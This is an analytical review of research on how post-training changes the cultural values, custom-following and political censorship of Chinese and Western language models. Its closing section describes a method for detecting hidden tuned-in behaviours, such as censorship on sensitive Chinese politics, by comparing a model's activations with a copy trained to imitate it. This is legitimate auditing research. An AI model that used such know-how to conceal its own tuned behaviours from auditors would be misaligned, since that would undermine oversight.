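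According to Ryan and colleagues, Yi's SFT data included a dataset made up almost entirely of Chinese text. Tuning on a language apparently doesn't give a model the typical opinions of its speakers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* describes a similar case, AceGPT-7B, which its developers post-trained on Arabic text. The model refused to answer one of the study's ten survey questions, and even when the researchers filled in a neutral value for that answer, it did not move towards Arab cultural values. They concluded that the Western lean owes more to the survey and its English wording than to the mix of training data. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from one model, but it fits the other doubts about the measure.

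Both Chinese pairs are small and date from late 2023 and early 2024, and two pairs can't represent Chinese developers in general. Later studies have confirmed the result after post-training in newer models, but they didn't test the base models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* gave Qwen2.5-72B a score of 0.827 for agreement with Chinese respondents when prompted in English, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.824 and DeepSeek-V3 0.795. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Qwen3-4B with American, Polish and Chinese respondents. No model matched its home country best, and Qwen's match with Chinese respondents was the worst of the nine. Qwen was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may partly explain its result.

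Their last experiment shows how easily tuning can change which public a model resembles. They trained Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples of survey answers from the five demographic groups it had matched worst. Its match with all five improved, but its worst matches shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people.

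## Qwen and Llama before and after tuning on World Values Survey questions

The two Chinese pairs that Ryan and colleagues tested were small, early models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents. Its tables cover 18 Qwen models from four generations and six Llama models, each before and after tuning. After tuning, half of the Qwen models were closer to the average respondent and half were further away. The tables compare each model only with people, so they don't show whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap between Qwen and Llama.

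### From survey answers to ten values

Zhang and colleagues describe every person and model by ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's basic values.

| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success through competence |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources |
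| Security | Safety and a stable society |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset or harm others |
| Tradition | Respect for religious and cultural customs |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature |

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* describes four questionnaires that Schwartz developed to measure these values. Zhang and colleagues instead used 242 general WVS questions, so they first had to decide which values each question relates to. They asked five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and used the majority answer.

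One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. "Very important" scores 1 point, and the other answers score 0.66, 0.33 and 0. A model that gives the four answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% therefore scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.865. All five models linked this question to stimulation and conformity, so the 0.865 counts towards both. That choice is odd because friendship seems closer to benevolence. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) also explains that Schwartz's theory groups stimulation with self-direction, which conflicts with conformity. The five models may agree only because they share a bias.

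The human results give another reason for doubt. The average respondent scored highest on universalism and power, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's scheme. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types, and the second largest, with 24.4% of people, scored low on all ten values. Some of these people may give low ratings to everything. Haslett and colleagues used z-scores to remove the effect of this habit before making comparisons.

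The formulas for people and models also differ. A person's score is the average over the relevant questions, while a model's score is a sum in which some questions count negatively. The published scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the code must rescale the sums. If it rescaled models' scores differently from people's, every model would appear shifted away from the human scores.

### Distances before and after tuning

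To compare checkpoints, Zhang and colleagues used UMAP, a method that draws data with many dimensions on a flat map. They asked each model the questions under 625 descriptions of a situation, which vary factors such as economic pressure and social rank, so each model appears as a cloud of points. The distance between the centre of that cloud and the centre of the human respondents is d.

They repeated the test with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, which makes a model write out some reasoning before it answers. The table below gives d for eight of the 24 pairs in both versions.

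| Model | Base, direct answer | Tuned, direct answer | Base, with reasoning | Tuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.072 | 4.448 | 2.871 | 1.900 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.406 | 10.603 | 6.718 | 3.881 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.361 | 0.851 | 5.088 | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.621 | 1.802 | 4.036 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2.264 | 4.872 | 3.090 | 1.742 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.704 | 7.736 | 4.063 | 5.405 |
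| Llama 3.2-1B | 2.349 | 0.867 | 2.095 | 1.614 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.889 | 6.177 | 4.442 | 1.795 |

Tuning brought the models' direct answers closer to people's in nine of 18 Qwen pairs and two of six Llama pairs. The apparent difference between Alibaba's and Meta's tuning depends on which models are compared. Qwen3-8B moved closer to people and Llama 3.1-8B moved away, while the smallest models in the table, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2-1B, did the opposite. Within Qwen3, the three larger models moved closer and the two smallest moved away, but Qwen2.5 shows no such pattern.

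When the models reasoned before answering, tuning reduced the distance in 12 of 18 Qwen pairs and five of six Llama pairs. In 12 of the 24 pairs, tuning had the opposite effect when the models answered directly, as would be expected if results on the two versions of the test were unrelated. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-0.6B, tuning more than quadrupled the distance when the model answered directly and nearly halved it when the model reasoned first.

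Some of the short distances at the base stage may also come from base models that spread their probability evenly over the options, which puts their scores near the middle of every scale. If the average person also scores near the middle, tuning will appear to move the model away from people as soon as the model starts to give definite answers.

### The angle and the claim about Qwen

Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen's tuning shifts values "almost directly toward the human reference direction". Their evidence includes an angle, θ, which ranges from 1.2 to 65.9 degrees across Qwen's tuned models. If a small angle means movement towards the human reference, the claim is wrong for much of the Qwen family. The angle grew after tuning in 12 of 18 pairs of base and tuned models, including all five Qwen3 pairs.

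The methods section defines d and θ as the length and angle of an arrow from a model's centre to the human centre, so θ doesn't measure the direction of tuning. The arrow always points at the human centre, so its angle must be relative to some other line, which the definition doesn't specify. After tuning, Llama 3.2-1B was only 0.867 from the human centre, yet it had the largest angle in either family, 89.4 degrees.

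The published numbers allow a rough check if θ is the angle from one fixed line and the base and tuned versions are on the same side of it. Under those assumptions, Qwen3-8B moved within about 4 degrees of the straight path to the human centre, which fits the claim very well, but Qwen2.5-7B went about 67 degrees off that path. Qwen2.5-7B travelled roughly 4 units. The table lists its change as 0.375 because that column gives only the difference between its distances from the human centre before and after tuning, which can be small even when a model moves a long way around the centre.

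The main text also doesn't match the appendix on Llama. It describes early Llama tuning as deviating considerably from the human direction, and newer generations as deviating less. In the appendix, Llama 2 and Llama 3 changed direction little, while Llama 3.2 had by far the largest angles.

### What the map loses

UMAP begins by finding each point's nearest neighbours in the original ten dimensions. It gives the link to each neighbour a weight of

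exp(−(D − ρ)/σ)

where D is the distance to that neighbour, ρ is the distance to the very nearest one, and σ adjusts for how crowded the surroundings are. The algorithm then arranges the points on the plane so that strongly linked ones end up close together.

For the nearest neighbour, D equals ρ, so the weight is always 1. A model that is 0.1 from the most similar human respondent gets the same full-strength link as a model that is 1.0 away. The map therefore discards much of the information about how far a model is from people, which d is supposed to measure.

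Researchers disagree about whether UMAP distances are meaningful. UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists meaningful distances between clusters among the method's goals, but even UMAP's defenders don't claim that it preserves the original distances. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, argue that such maps of cell data are useful because they keep similar cells together, but concede that the distances are distorted. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, allows readers to infer that two distant points are unrelated, but not that one pair is twice as unrelated as another. It also calls the axes arbitrary, which casts doubt on angles measured on the map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that repeated runs on the same data can produce different maps.

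Zhang and colleagues' own numbers show the distortion. They report some models' distances from the average person in the full ten dimensions, and for five GPT models they also report d.

| Model | Distance in ten dimensions | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 5.275 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 3.876 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 4.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.066 | 5.032 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.138 | 4.728 |

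Of the five models, GPT-4o is the closest to people when distance is measured in ten dimensions, but the furthest from them on the map. A change of 0.5 or 1 on the map could therefore easily be in the opposite direction in the original data. The differences between the models are fairly small, so they don't prove that the large changes in the Qwen and Llama tables are artefacts.

All the distances and angles in the base-to-tuned tables come from the projected map. The ten-dimensional table includes five Qwen and two Llama models, but it has only one entry for each and doesn't label them as base or tuned, so it can't replace the comparison on the map.

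### Do newer models settle on a narrow set of values?

Zhang and colleagues' broadest claim is that advanced models converge on a small, idealised region outside the range of human values. They call this "value crystallization" and attribute it to both pretraining and alignment. If Chinese and Western models do converge on the same region, comparing their base and post-trained versions could show where this shared bias arises.

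Measured in ten dimensions rather than on the map, the largest distance between two countries' populations was 0.484, on a measure that combines the difference in averages with the difference in spread. Most models were further than that from even their closest country, and the difference in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. DeepSeek's chat model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GPT-4o were at similar distances from the average person, between 0.920 and 0.952. All three most resembled the rarest of the five human types, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

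Yet the models differ more than "a narrow set" suggests. Nine of the 12 closed models resembled that rare type, but six of the nine were OpenAI's. Four of the five Qwen models were closest to the people who score low on everything. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was a distance of 0.536 from the average person, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 away.

The models' position at the edge of the human map is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues built the map from human answers and then placed the models on it. Islam and Fleischer (2026) found in *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP* that UMAP often puts newly added points on the outskirts of a cluster even when they belong inside it. At each step, the algorithm pulls a new point towards one neighbour and pushes it away from several random points, typically five. Near a boundary, most of those pushes come from the same side, so they drive the point outwards.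 The models may well lie outside the human range, but the map would tend to show them near its edge even if they did not.

In 11 of 21 models, the answers varied less than those of any national population, but the two kinds of variation are not directly comparable. A population's answers vary because people differ, while the variation measured in a model is in how that one model responds to 625 described situations. A single person answering in those situations would probably also vary less than a country does.

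Newer models also don't consistently vary less. GPT-3.5 had a spread of 0.099 on the map and GPT-5 had 0.150, while the two Claude 4.6 models had the highest spreads, 0.453 and 0.480. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a trend toward less variation with a series from GPT-2 to GPT-5, in which the clouds become denser. But GPT-2 is a base model and GPT-5 is a post-trained assistant, so the series can't separate progress between generations from the effect of post-training.

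The core also doesn't seem fixed, since a single prompt raised the tuned Qwen2.5-7B's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. Tang, Pan and colleagues likewise found in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that models' value rankings aren't stable.

Zhang and colleagues classified one value, tradition, as fixed by pretraining in the same Qwen model, because neither prompts, reasoning, SFT nor DPO changed it enough to pass their threshold. The largest change, 0.227 from SFT, narrowly missed that threshold, which their other classifications imply is between 0.240 and 0.263. They started from a model that Alibaba had already tuned, so its attitude to tradition could just as well have come from that tuning.

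### From distance to people to distance between models

Two models can be equally far from the average person in opposite directions. On a flat map, the distance between a Qwen model and a Llama model can be anywhere from the difference between their d values to the sum of them.

This allows a gap between 3.9 and 7.3 for the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, and between 5.9 and 9.5 for the tuned versions. The ranges overlap, so tuning could have moved the two models closer together or further apart, even though Qwen moved towards people and Llama moved away. The ten-dimensional figures constrain the gap even less. Qwen2.5-7B is 0.909 from the average person and Llama 3-8B is 0.890, so the two models could be anywhere from almost identical to about 1.8 apart.

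A global average also can't show whether a model's answers have moved closer to those of Chinese or American respondents. Zhang and colleagues would need to report the distance to each group separately at each stage.

The study does include a regression that looks as though it could separate the stages. For each of the ten values, Zhang and colleagues fit

v = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ stage + β₃ family + ε

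where "stage" is 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned one, and ε is the error. But under this equation, two families of the same size differ by the same amount before and after tuning, because β₂ shifts every family equally. It assumes away the change that the stage comparison is designed to find. Adding a term for stage multiplied by family would fix this, and its coefficient would be the tuned gap minus the base gap.

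Calculating the base gap and the tuned gap for each value requires the ten average scores of each Qwen and Llama checkpoint under the same prompt, but not a map. Scores for each question would be even better, because other researchers could then drop questions whose assignment to a value is doubtful, such as the one about friends.

Zhang and colleagues' data statement lists processed questionnaires and data splits on GitHub, and a separate statement lists the evaluation code. Neither mentions the models' answers or their ten scores, so the released data as described are not enough to calculate the gaps. However, the weights of all 24 pairs are public, so anyone could repeat the measurement. Without the 625 situations, this would take 242 questions for each of 48 checkpoints, or 11,616 prompts. Running the prompts again in Chinese would double that number and address another limitation, since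 Zhang and colleagues worked mainly in English.

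## Qwen, DeepSeek and Western models before and after tuning on everyday dilemmas

The WVS distances for Qwen and Llama show how far each model is from the average respondent, but not which way tuning moved it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models everyday situations in which a local custom conflicts with what someone would rather do. They counted how often the models favored the person's wish, a simpler measure that does show direction. Tuning made Llama and Qwen do this more often, and OLMo, DeepSeek and Mistral less often. Each group includes an American and a Chinese model, so the direction doesn't depend on the developer's country.

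### One dilemma and its variants

The PACT benchmark presents models with situations in which a custom conflicts with a person's preference. For example, a guest visiting a host in Japan would rather keep their shoes on, but the custom is to take them off. The guest is called the "actor" and the host the "receiver". The model reads the situation, the custom, the preference and a short description of both people. It must then choose between following the culture and allowing the preference, and justify its choice in one sentence.

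Borah and colleagues vary who wants what:

| Configuration | Guest prefers | Host prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shoes on | shoes off |
| 2 | shoes off | shoes on |
| 3 | shoes on | shoes on |

They left out the case in which both people want the shoes off, because nothing conflicts there. In the third configuration, where both share the preference, only the custom conflicts with it, and most models were more lenient. On one set of scenarios, tuned Llama allowed the preference 75% of the time when both people shared it, 35% when only the actor had it and 37% when only the receiver did. Tuned Mistral nearly always followed the custom, even when neither person wanted to.

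*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) supplied 2,633 of the scenarios, which are social situations from 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, a collection of statements about customs, supplied another 4,007. GPT-4o wrote the conflicting preferences, and four annotators judged 96% of a sample of 200 to be plausible. Borah and colleagues combined each of the 6,640 scenarios with three settings for the two people's countries (the same, close or far apart) and 16 mixes of age and gender. This produced 48 versions of each scenario, or 318,720 in all, but the comparison of base and tuned models uses only five pairs of models.

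### Which way tuning moved each model

The percentages below show how often the tuned models allowed the preference. The last column comes from a separate test on 63 NormAd scenarios, in which the models were asked what they would do in the actor's place.

| Model | Effect of tuning | CultureAtlas | NormAd | "What would you do?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (US) | towards preferences, large | 34.2 | 44.8 | 24.4 |
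| Qwen3-4B (China) | towards preferences, mild | 12.6 | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B (US) | towards norms | 3.2 | 20.7 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B (China) | towards norms | 23.8 | 2.1 | 38.6 |
| Mistral-7B (France) | towards norms, largest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 42.6 |

Qwen is the most informative case for finding where a lean towards custom might come from. Tuning made Qwen more lenient, but the tuned model still allowed the preference in only about a tenth of cases, so the base model must have followed the norm nearly always. Alibaba's tuning therefore can't have caused the lean, though the base model's answers may have a more mundane explanation than its training corpus. Tuning made DeepSeek less lenient, so it did contribute to that model's lean.

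The national pattern seen among the finished Llama, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models does not hold once Mistral and OLMo are added. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini were the most lenient on the main benchmark, while both Chinese models mostly followed custom, as the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures would predict. Negru and colleagues reported a national pattern after comparing models from the same four families. But Mistral, the French model, was the strictest of all, and on CultureAtlas the American OLMo followed custom more often than either Chinese model.

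The effect of tuning on the difference between Western and Chinese models also depends on which Western model is used. Tuning raised Llama's rate more than Qwen's and lowered DeepSeek's, so Llama's rate rose relative to both. Mistral's rate fell relative to both, because Mistral moved furthest towards norms. A researcher who tested only one Western model could therefore conclude that tuning makes Western models more individualist relative to Chinese ones, or less, depending on the model.

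Responses to individual scenarios don't divide by the models' country of origin either. In one scenario, a couple in China can involve their families in planning the wedding, as is customary, or plan it privately. DeepSeek allowed private planning every time, Llama and Qwen 44% of the time, and Mistral and OLMo never.

Leniency should not be read as an American trait either. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in the same kinds of situation. Americans chose the personal preference 22.9% of the time, slightly less than Indians and Britons (both 23.9%) and far less than Brazilians (42.1%). Yet the United States scores highest of these countries on Hofstede's individualism scale, and Brazil scores lowest. None of the participants came from China, so the study can't show whether tuning moved any model towards or away from Chinese people's choices.

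### The explanation from model cards

Borah and colleagues compared the five model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, to find out why the models shifted in different directions. Meta describes Llama's tuning as SFT and RLHF for helpfulness and safety. Borah and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may treat a person's stated wish as a legitimate goal. Mistral and DeepSeek mention little beyond instruction fine-tuning, which gives less reason to expect such a shift. Borah and colleagues call this analysis correlational because the cards don't reveal the full training data or the criteria for rewarding answers.

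The explanation is weak even as a correlation. The Allen Institute for AI also used preference tuning on OLMo, yet OLMo moved towards norms. Borah and colleagues also think Qwen's shift was mild because its model card emphasises control over the model more than human preferences. But the card, as reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507*, lists "markedly better alignment with user preferences" among the main improvements. By their reasoning, Qwen should have moved about as much as Llama.

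Preference tuning rewards answers that raters like, so the method itself does not favour a person's own preferences over custom. A rater may well like the advice that a guest should take off their shoes in a Japanese home, even if the guest would rather keep them on.

A model card may not describe the training that produced a model's habits. Alibaba tuned the original Qwen3-4B by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, so some of its habits could come from the larger models' tuning. If the later version tested here inherited those habits, its own card would not explain where they came from.

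### How far the directions can be trusted

The tuned models' ranking depends heavily on the question. When the models were asked what they would personally do, OLMo was the most lenient of the five and Mistral the second most lenient, although Mistral had almost never allowed a preference on the main benchmark. Smaller changes to the question also affect the rates. The CultureAtlas figures in the table come from a prompt that asked models to balance norms and preferences, and without that request DeepSeek's rate was 16.0%. In a test of age and gender cues, Llama's rate was 74%, far above either of its figures in the table.

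Answer order is a particular concern for the base models. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the two actions, but in their published prompts the label for following culture always comes before the label for allowing the preference. A bias towards the first label would make a base model appear to favour custom, and if tuning removed that bias, the model would appear to shift towards personal preference. This could explain the results for Llama and Qwen, but not the opposite shifts in the other three models.

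Even tuned models' answers depend on the order of the options. In a check on the survey-style questions, Qwen answered that it would personally follow the norm 93% of the time when that option came first and 68% when it came second. This 25-point difference is larger than the effect of tuning on CultureAtlas, where Qwen's rate was under 13% after tuning and lower before it, a shift of less than 13 points. OLMo chose the norm more often when it came second (88%) than when it came first (42%). Borah and colleagues report no such check for the base versions.

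The models are also small, and some are old. DeepSeek-7B dates from 2023, and even the smaller DeepSeek V4 base has about 40 times as many parameters. Qwen has since released another 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B. Borah and colleagues also tested larger tuned models, averaging over the prompts with and without the request for balance. The rate for Llama was 33.7% at 8 billion parameters and 29.0% at 70 billion, while Qwen's was 13.1% at 4 billion and 16.7% at 30 billion. The gap between the two families fell from about 21 points to 12. They didn't test the larger base versions, so it's unclear whether tuning shifts large models in the same directions.

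*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a better set of models for this comparison, with seven pairs of base and instruct models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Four pairs are from Qwen and three are from Llama and Mistral. The paper looks for moral concepts in the models' internal representations, which could reveal differences that a forced choice between two labels hides. But finding a concept inside a model doesn't show which value the model will favor when two conflict.

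### A larger Qwen model under value conflicts

Zhang and colleagues at East China Normal University (not the team that measured WVS distances) examined how a larger base model handles such conflicts in an exploratory appendix to their study of ten tuned models. They gave Qwen2.5-32B and its instruct version the same scenarios and prompts, and GPT-4o scored both models' answers.

The study has 36 scenario templates, three for each of 12 pairs of opposing Schwartz values. In one template, which sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses, and stopping to help means giving up the record. GPT-4o fills in details, such as an Olympic marathon and a heart attack, to make five versions of each template. In the neutral condition, the model only has to say what the athlete should do and why. Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt in three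 ways.

The model answered from an assigned perspective, as someone who cares about records or someone who puts compassion before victory. The judge rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like a person guided by a given value. In both versions of Qwen, the rating was highest when the persona supported the value and lowest when it opposed the value, with the neutral answer generally in between. The base model could therefore already argue from an assigned point of view. This is unsurprising for a model trained to continue text, and it is little evidence of which side the model favours without a persona.

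In the negative framing, the prompt said that critics consider a value harmful and asked the model to discuss its downsides. The judge scored the answer's attitude to the value from −2 (rejection) to +2 (strong defence). The base model already scored above zero on self-direction and universalism, and below zero on power, achievement and hedonism. The ten finished models, both Western and Chinese, showed the same division on average. Tuning sharpened this division in Qwen. The score for power fell from −0.67 to −1.35 and the score for universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58, which widened the gap between them from 0.82 to 1.93.

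This is the best evidence in the comparison that some of a tuned Qwen model's value profile comes from before tuning. The sharpening is harder to interpret. A base model's off-topic answers will often score near zero, so tuning could move its scores away from zero just by making its answers clearer. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against three human raters, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But all 150 answers in that check came from tuned models, so the judge's accuracy on a base model's text is unknown.

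*The Wedge Questions* describes a similar effect inside models. Post-training makes their written answers more alike but seems to sharpen the distinctions between cultures in their internal representations. The paper suggests this happens because a model must recognise where cultures differ to give consistently neutral answers. Qwen's results are at most a parallel, because they concern values rather than cultures.

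The third test added pressure with a prompt that announced an emergency, forbade compromise and demanded an immediate choice between two options, each of which put one value first. The next table shows how much each value's priority relative to the other nine changed from the neutral condition. The second column gives the value's rank in the forced choice.

| Value | Option | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
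| Power | A | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | A | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | A | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | B | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | B | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning was associated with a substantial recalibration of how Qwen responds to pressure. But the untuned model's apparent preference for power in a crisis, and its reduction after tuning, could also be explained by the order of the options. In their list of scenarios, power, achievement, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism always come first, and the opposing value always comes second. The prompt makes the first value option A and the second option B, and Zhang and colleagues mention no shuffling. In the base model, all three A values in the table rose and both B values fell, as would happen if the model tended to choose A regardless of content.

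The neutral condition has no lettered options, so this bias would appear only under pressure and look like a reaction to it. Reversing the options would test the explanation. If the base model still put power first when power was option B, the original reading would be much more convincing.

The tuned model's results don't show the same split between A and B, and they resemble those of other tuned models. Under pressure, hedonism lost priority in all ten models in the main study and stimulation in nine, while conformity gained priority in eight. The ten included GPT, Claude and Gemini as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. If the base result holds up, tuning moved Qwen2.5 towards a response to pressure that American and Chinese assistants largely share. But Zhang and colleagues tested no Western base model, so they can't say whether Western models also acquire this response through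 tuning or already have it after pretraining.

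## Censored answers in Qwen and DeepSeek before and after post-training

Questions about Chinese politics separate Chinese models from Western ones far more sharply than surveys or everyday dilemmas do. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, gave nine finished models 145 such questions in Chinese. BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. A gap this wide should be easier to trace to a training stage than a difference of a few points on a scale of tradition. The evidence from Qwen and DeepSeek points mostly to post-training, but it mainly concerns what a model will say about a few subjects, which may have little to do with its values on other subjects.

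### What the refusal rates measure

Pan and Xu drew their questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and pages of the Chinese Wikipedia that the government had individually blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, testing the older models in 2023 and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. To count refusals, they searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The results agreed with other evaluations, including human ones, in over 90% of cases. But the phrases also include "I do not know", so the count doesn't distinguish between a model withholding information and not having it.

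Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out the key facts as completely inaccurate. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. Some of the errors look like evasion. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered only that the government manages the internet according to law. Other errors could be ignorance. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu accept that a model with little training data on a subject may invent an answer.

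Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English to test whether training text explains the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Text from the Chinese web should matter more when the prompt is in Chinese, and the models did refuse more often in Chinese. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't account for the whole gap.

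This argument is unconvincing because models carry over much of what they learn in one language to another. Developers can also filter English text before pretraining and write refusals in either language for post-training. A small language effect is therefore compatible with a cause at either stage.

Pan and Xu's other comparison used 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, which is evidence against weaker technology or different commercial goals as the main cause of the refusals. It is weaker evidence against the pretraining corpus as the cause because, as Pan and Xu point out, censors have spent decades removing certain subjects from the Chinese web. A corpus taken from that web would have gaps on the subjects that Chinese models refuse to discuss.

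The refusals may also come from outside the model. Pan and Xu sent their questions to the developers' online services, where a separate filter can block an answer before it reaches the user. When they tested Ernie Bot manually, it displayed a request to change the subject and then erased the conversation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, likewise attributes some missing answers to the provider's filter rather than the model. Researchers can avoid these filters by running downloaded weights.

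### What Chinese rules require at each stage

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, among other things. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing cybersecurity and data laws. According to official figures that Pan and Xu cite, 238 services completed registration in 2024.

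The tested version of ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models to predate the Measures, and it had by far the lowest refusal rate. This fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but unlike the other three, ChatGLM came out of academic research, which may also explain the difference.

A later national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out practical requirements for developers at every stage. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

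| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Preparing the data | Filter all training data, for pretraining as well as tuning |
| Training | Treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality |
| Testing the answers | At least 90% of sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks |
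| Refusing | Refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer all others |

The listed risks include undermining national unity and harming the country's image, but also pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Much of the filtering therefore has nothing to do with politics. A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. The draft of that standard, which CSET also translated, counts criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. CSET has not found a public copy of the final text.

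The developer could have complied with the rules by filtering the training data, tuning the model or adding a filter to the service. Even if the rules cause a censored answer, they don't show which of these methods produced it.

The standard also gives developers a reason to avoid blanket refusals. Its suggested tests include at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about China would fail these tests, while one that gave the official position could pass both these and the safety tests.

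None of this shows how strictly developers apply the standard, and CSET doubts that the government can enforce its tougher parts. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so those models could at most have followed the February 2024 technical document on which it is based.

### Evidence from base checkpoints

In a May 2026 test, Qwen3.5-9B-Base reportedly gave accurate answers on censored topics that its tuned version withholds. If so, corpus filtering can't have removed the information on these topics, and post-training is the obvious place to look for the cause.

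A base model may answer accurately about what happened in Beijing in June 1989 even if the developer removed most discussion of it from the corpus, because a few foreign news reports or encyclopedia entries may be enough for the model to learn the facts. An accurate answer also doesn't show how the model would judge the events. Its judgment could depend on whether the prompt reads like an encyclopedia or an official newspaper.

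Option order can bias a model's answers to values surveys, but it is unlikely to produce an answer that names the event and its victims. The prompt's format can still affect the answer, but the sample code on Qwen's page for the base checkpoint uses a chat message, so researchers can run the base and post-trained versions in the same format.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares models' activations rather than their answers. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it reads a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a base model to reproduce a tuned model's activations on thousands of ordinary user prompts. The resulting copy imitates the tuned model on everyday subjects. But if tuning changed how the model handles a subject that seldom comes up in ordinary prompts, the copy cannot learn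 that change, and the two models' activations will differ when they read about that subject.

For a prompt x, the size of the difference is

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l,copy(x) − h_l,tuned(x)‖

where h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. A second score compares only the direction of the activations and ignores their length. To judge whether a group of prompts stands out, Haselhorst and colleagues turned its average score into a z-score relative to a set of harmless prompts. A z of 0 means that the group is typical, and they treated anything above 1.645 as being in the top 5%. The results for the two Chinese families were as follows.

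| Model family | Prompts | z, size | z, direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | politically sensitive | 4.33 | 5.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | related but outside the target | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-7B | politically sensitive | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-7B | related but outside the target | 0.41 | −0.27 |

In a wider comparison of Qwen's base and instruct versions, covering 518 groups of prompts from recipes to requests for weapons, the group on sensitive Chinese politics scored highest. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Llama 2's base and instruct versions in the same way, that group scored below the average for harmless prompts. Not every kind of assistant training therefore produces the difference seen in Qwen.

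The DeepSeek result is much weaker. It barely passes the threshold for size and falls well short of the one for direction, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten of the 518.

It's also unclear which DeepSeek checkpoints the paper compares. One appendix lists the Qwen and DeepSeek suspects as base checkpoints, but then describes training Qwen's base model to match its instruct version. A later appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the suspect, which fits that description, so the Qwen result almost certainly compares the base and instruct versions. The only DeepSeek checkpoint named in the appendices is the 7B base. Unless the other model was DeepSeek's chat version, the DeepSeek result is not evidence about the company's post-training.

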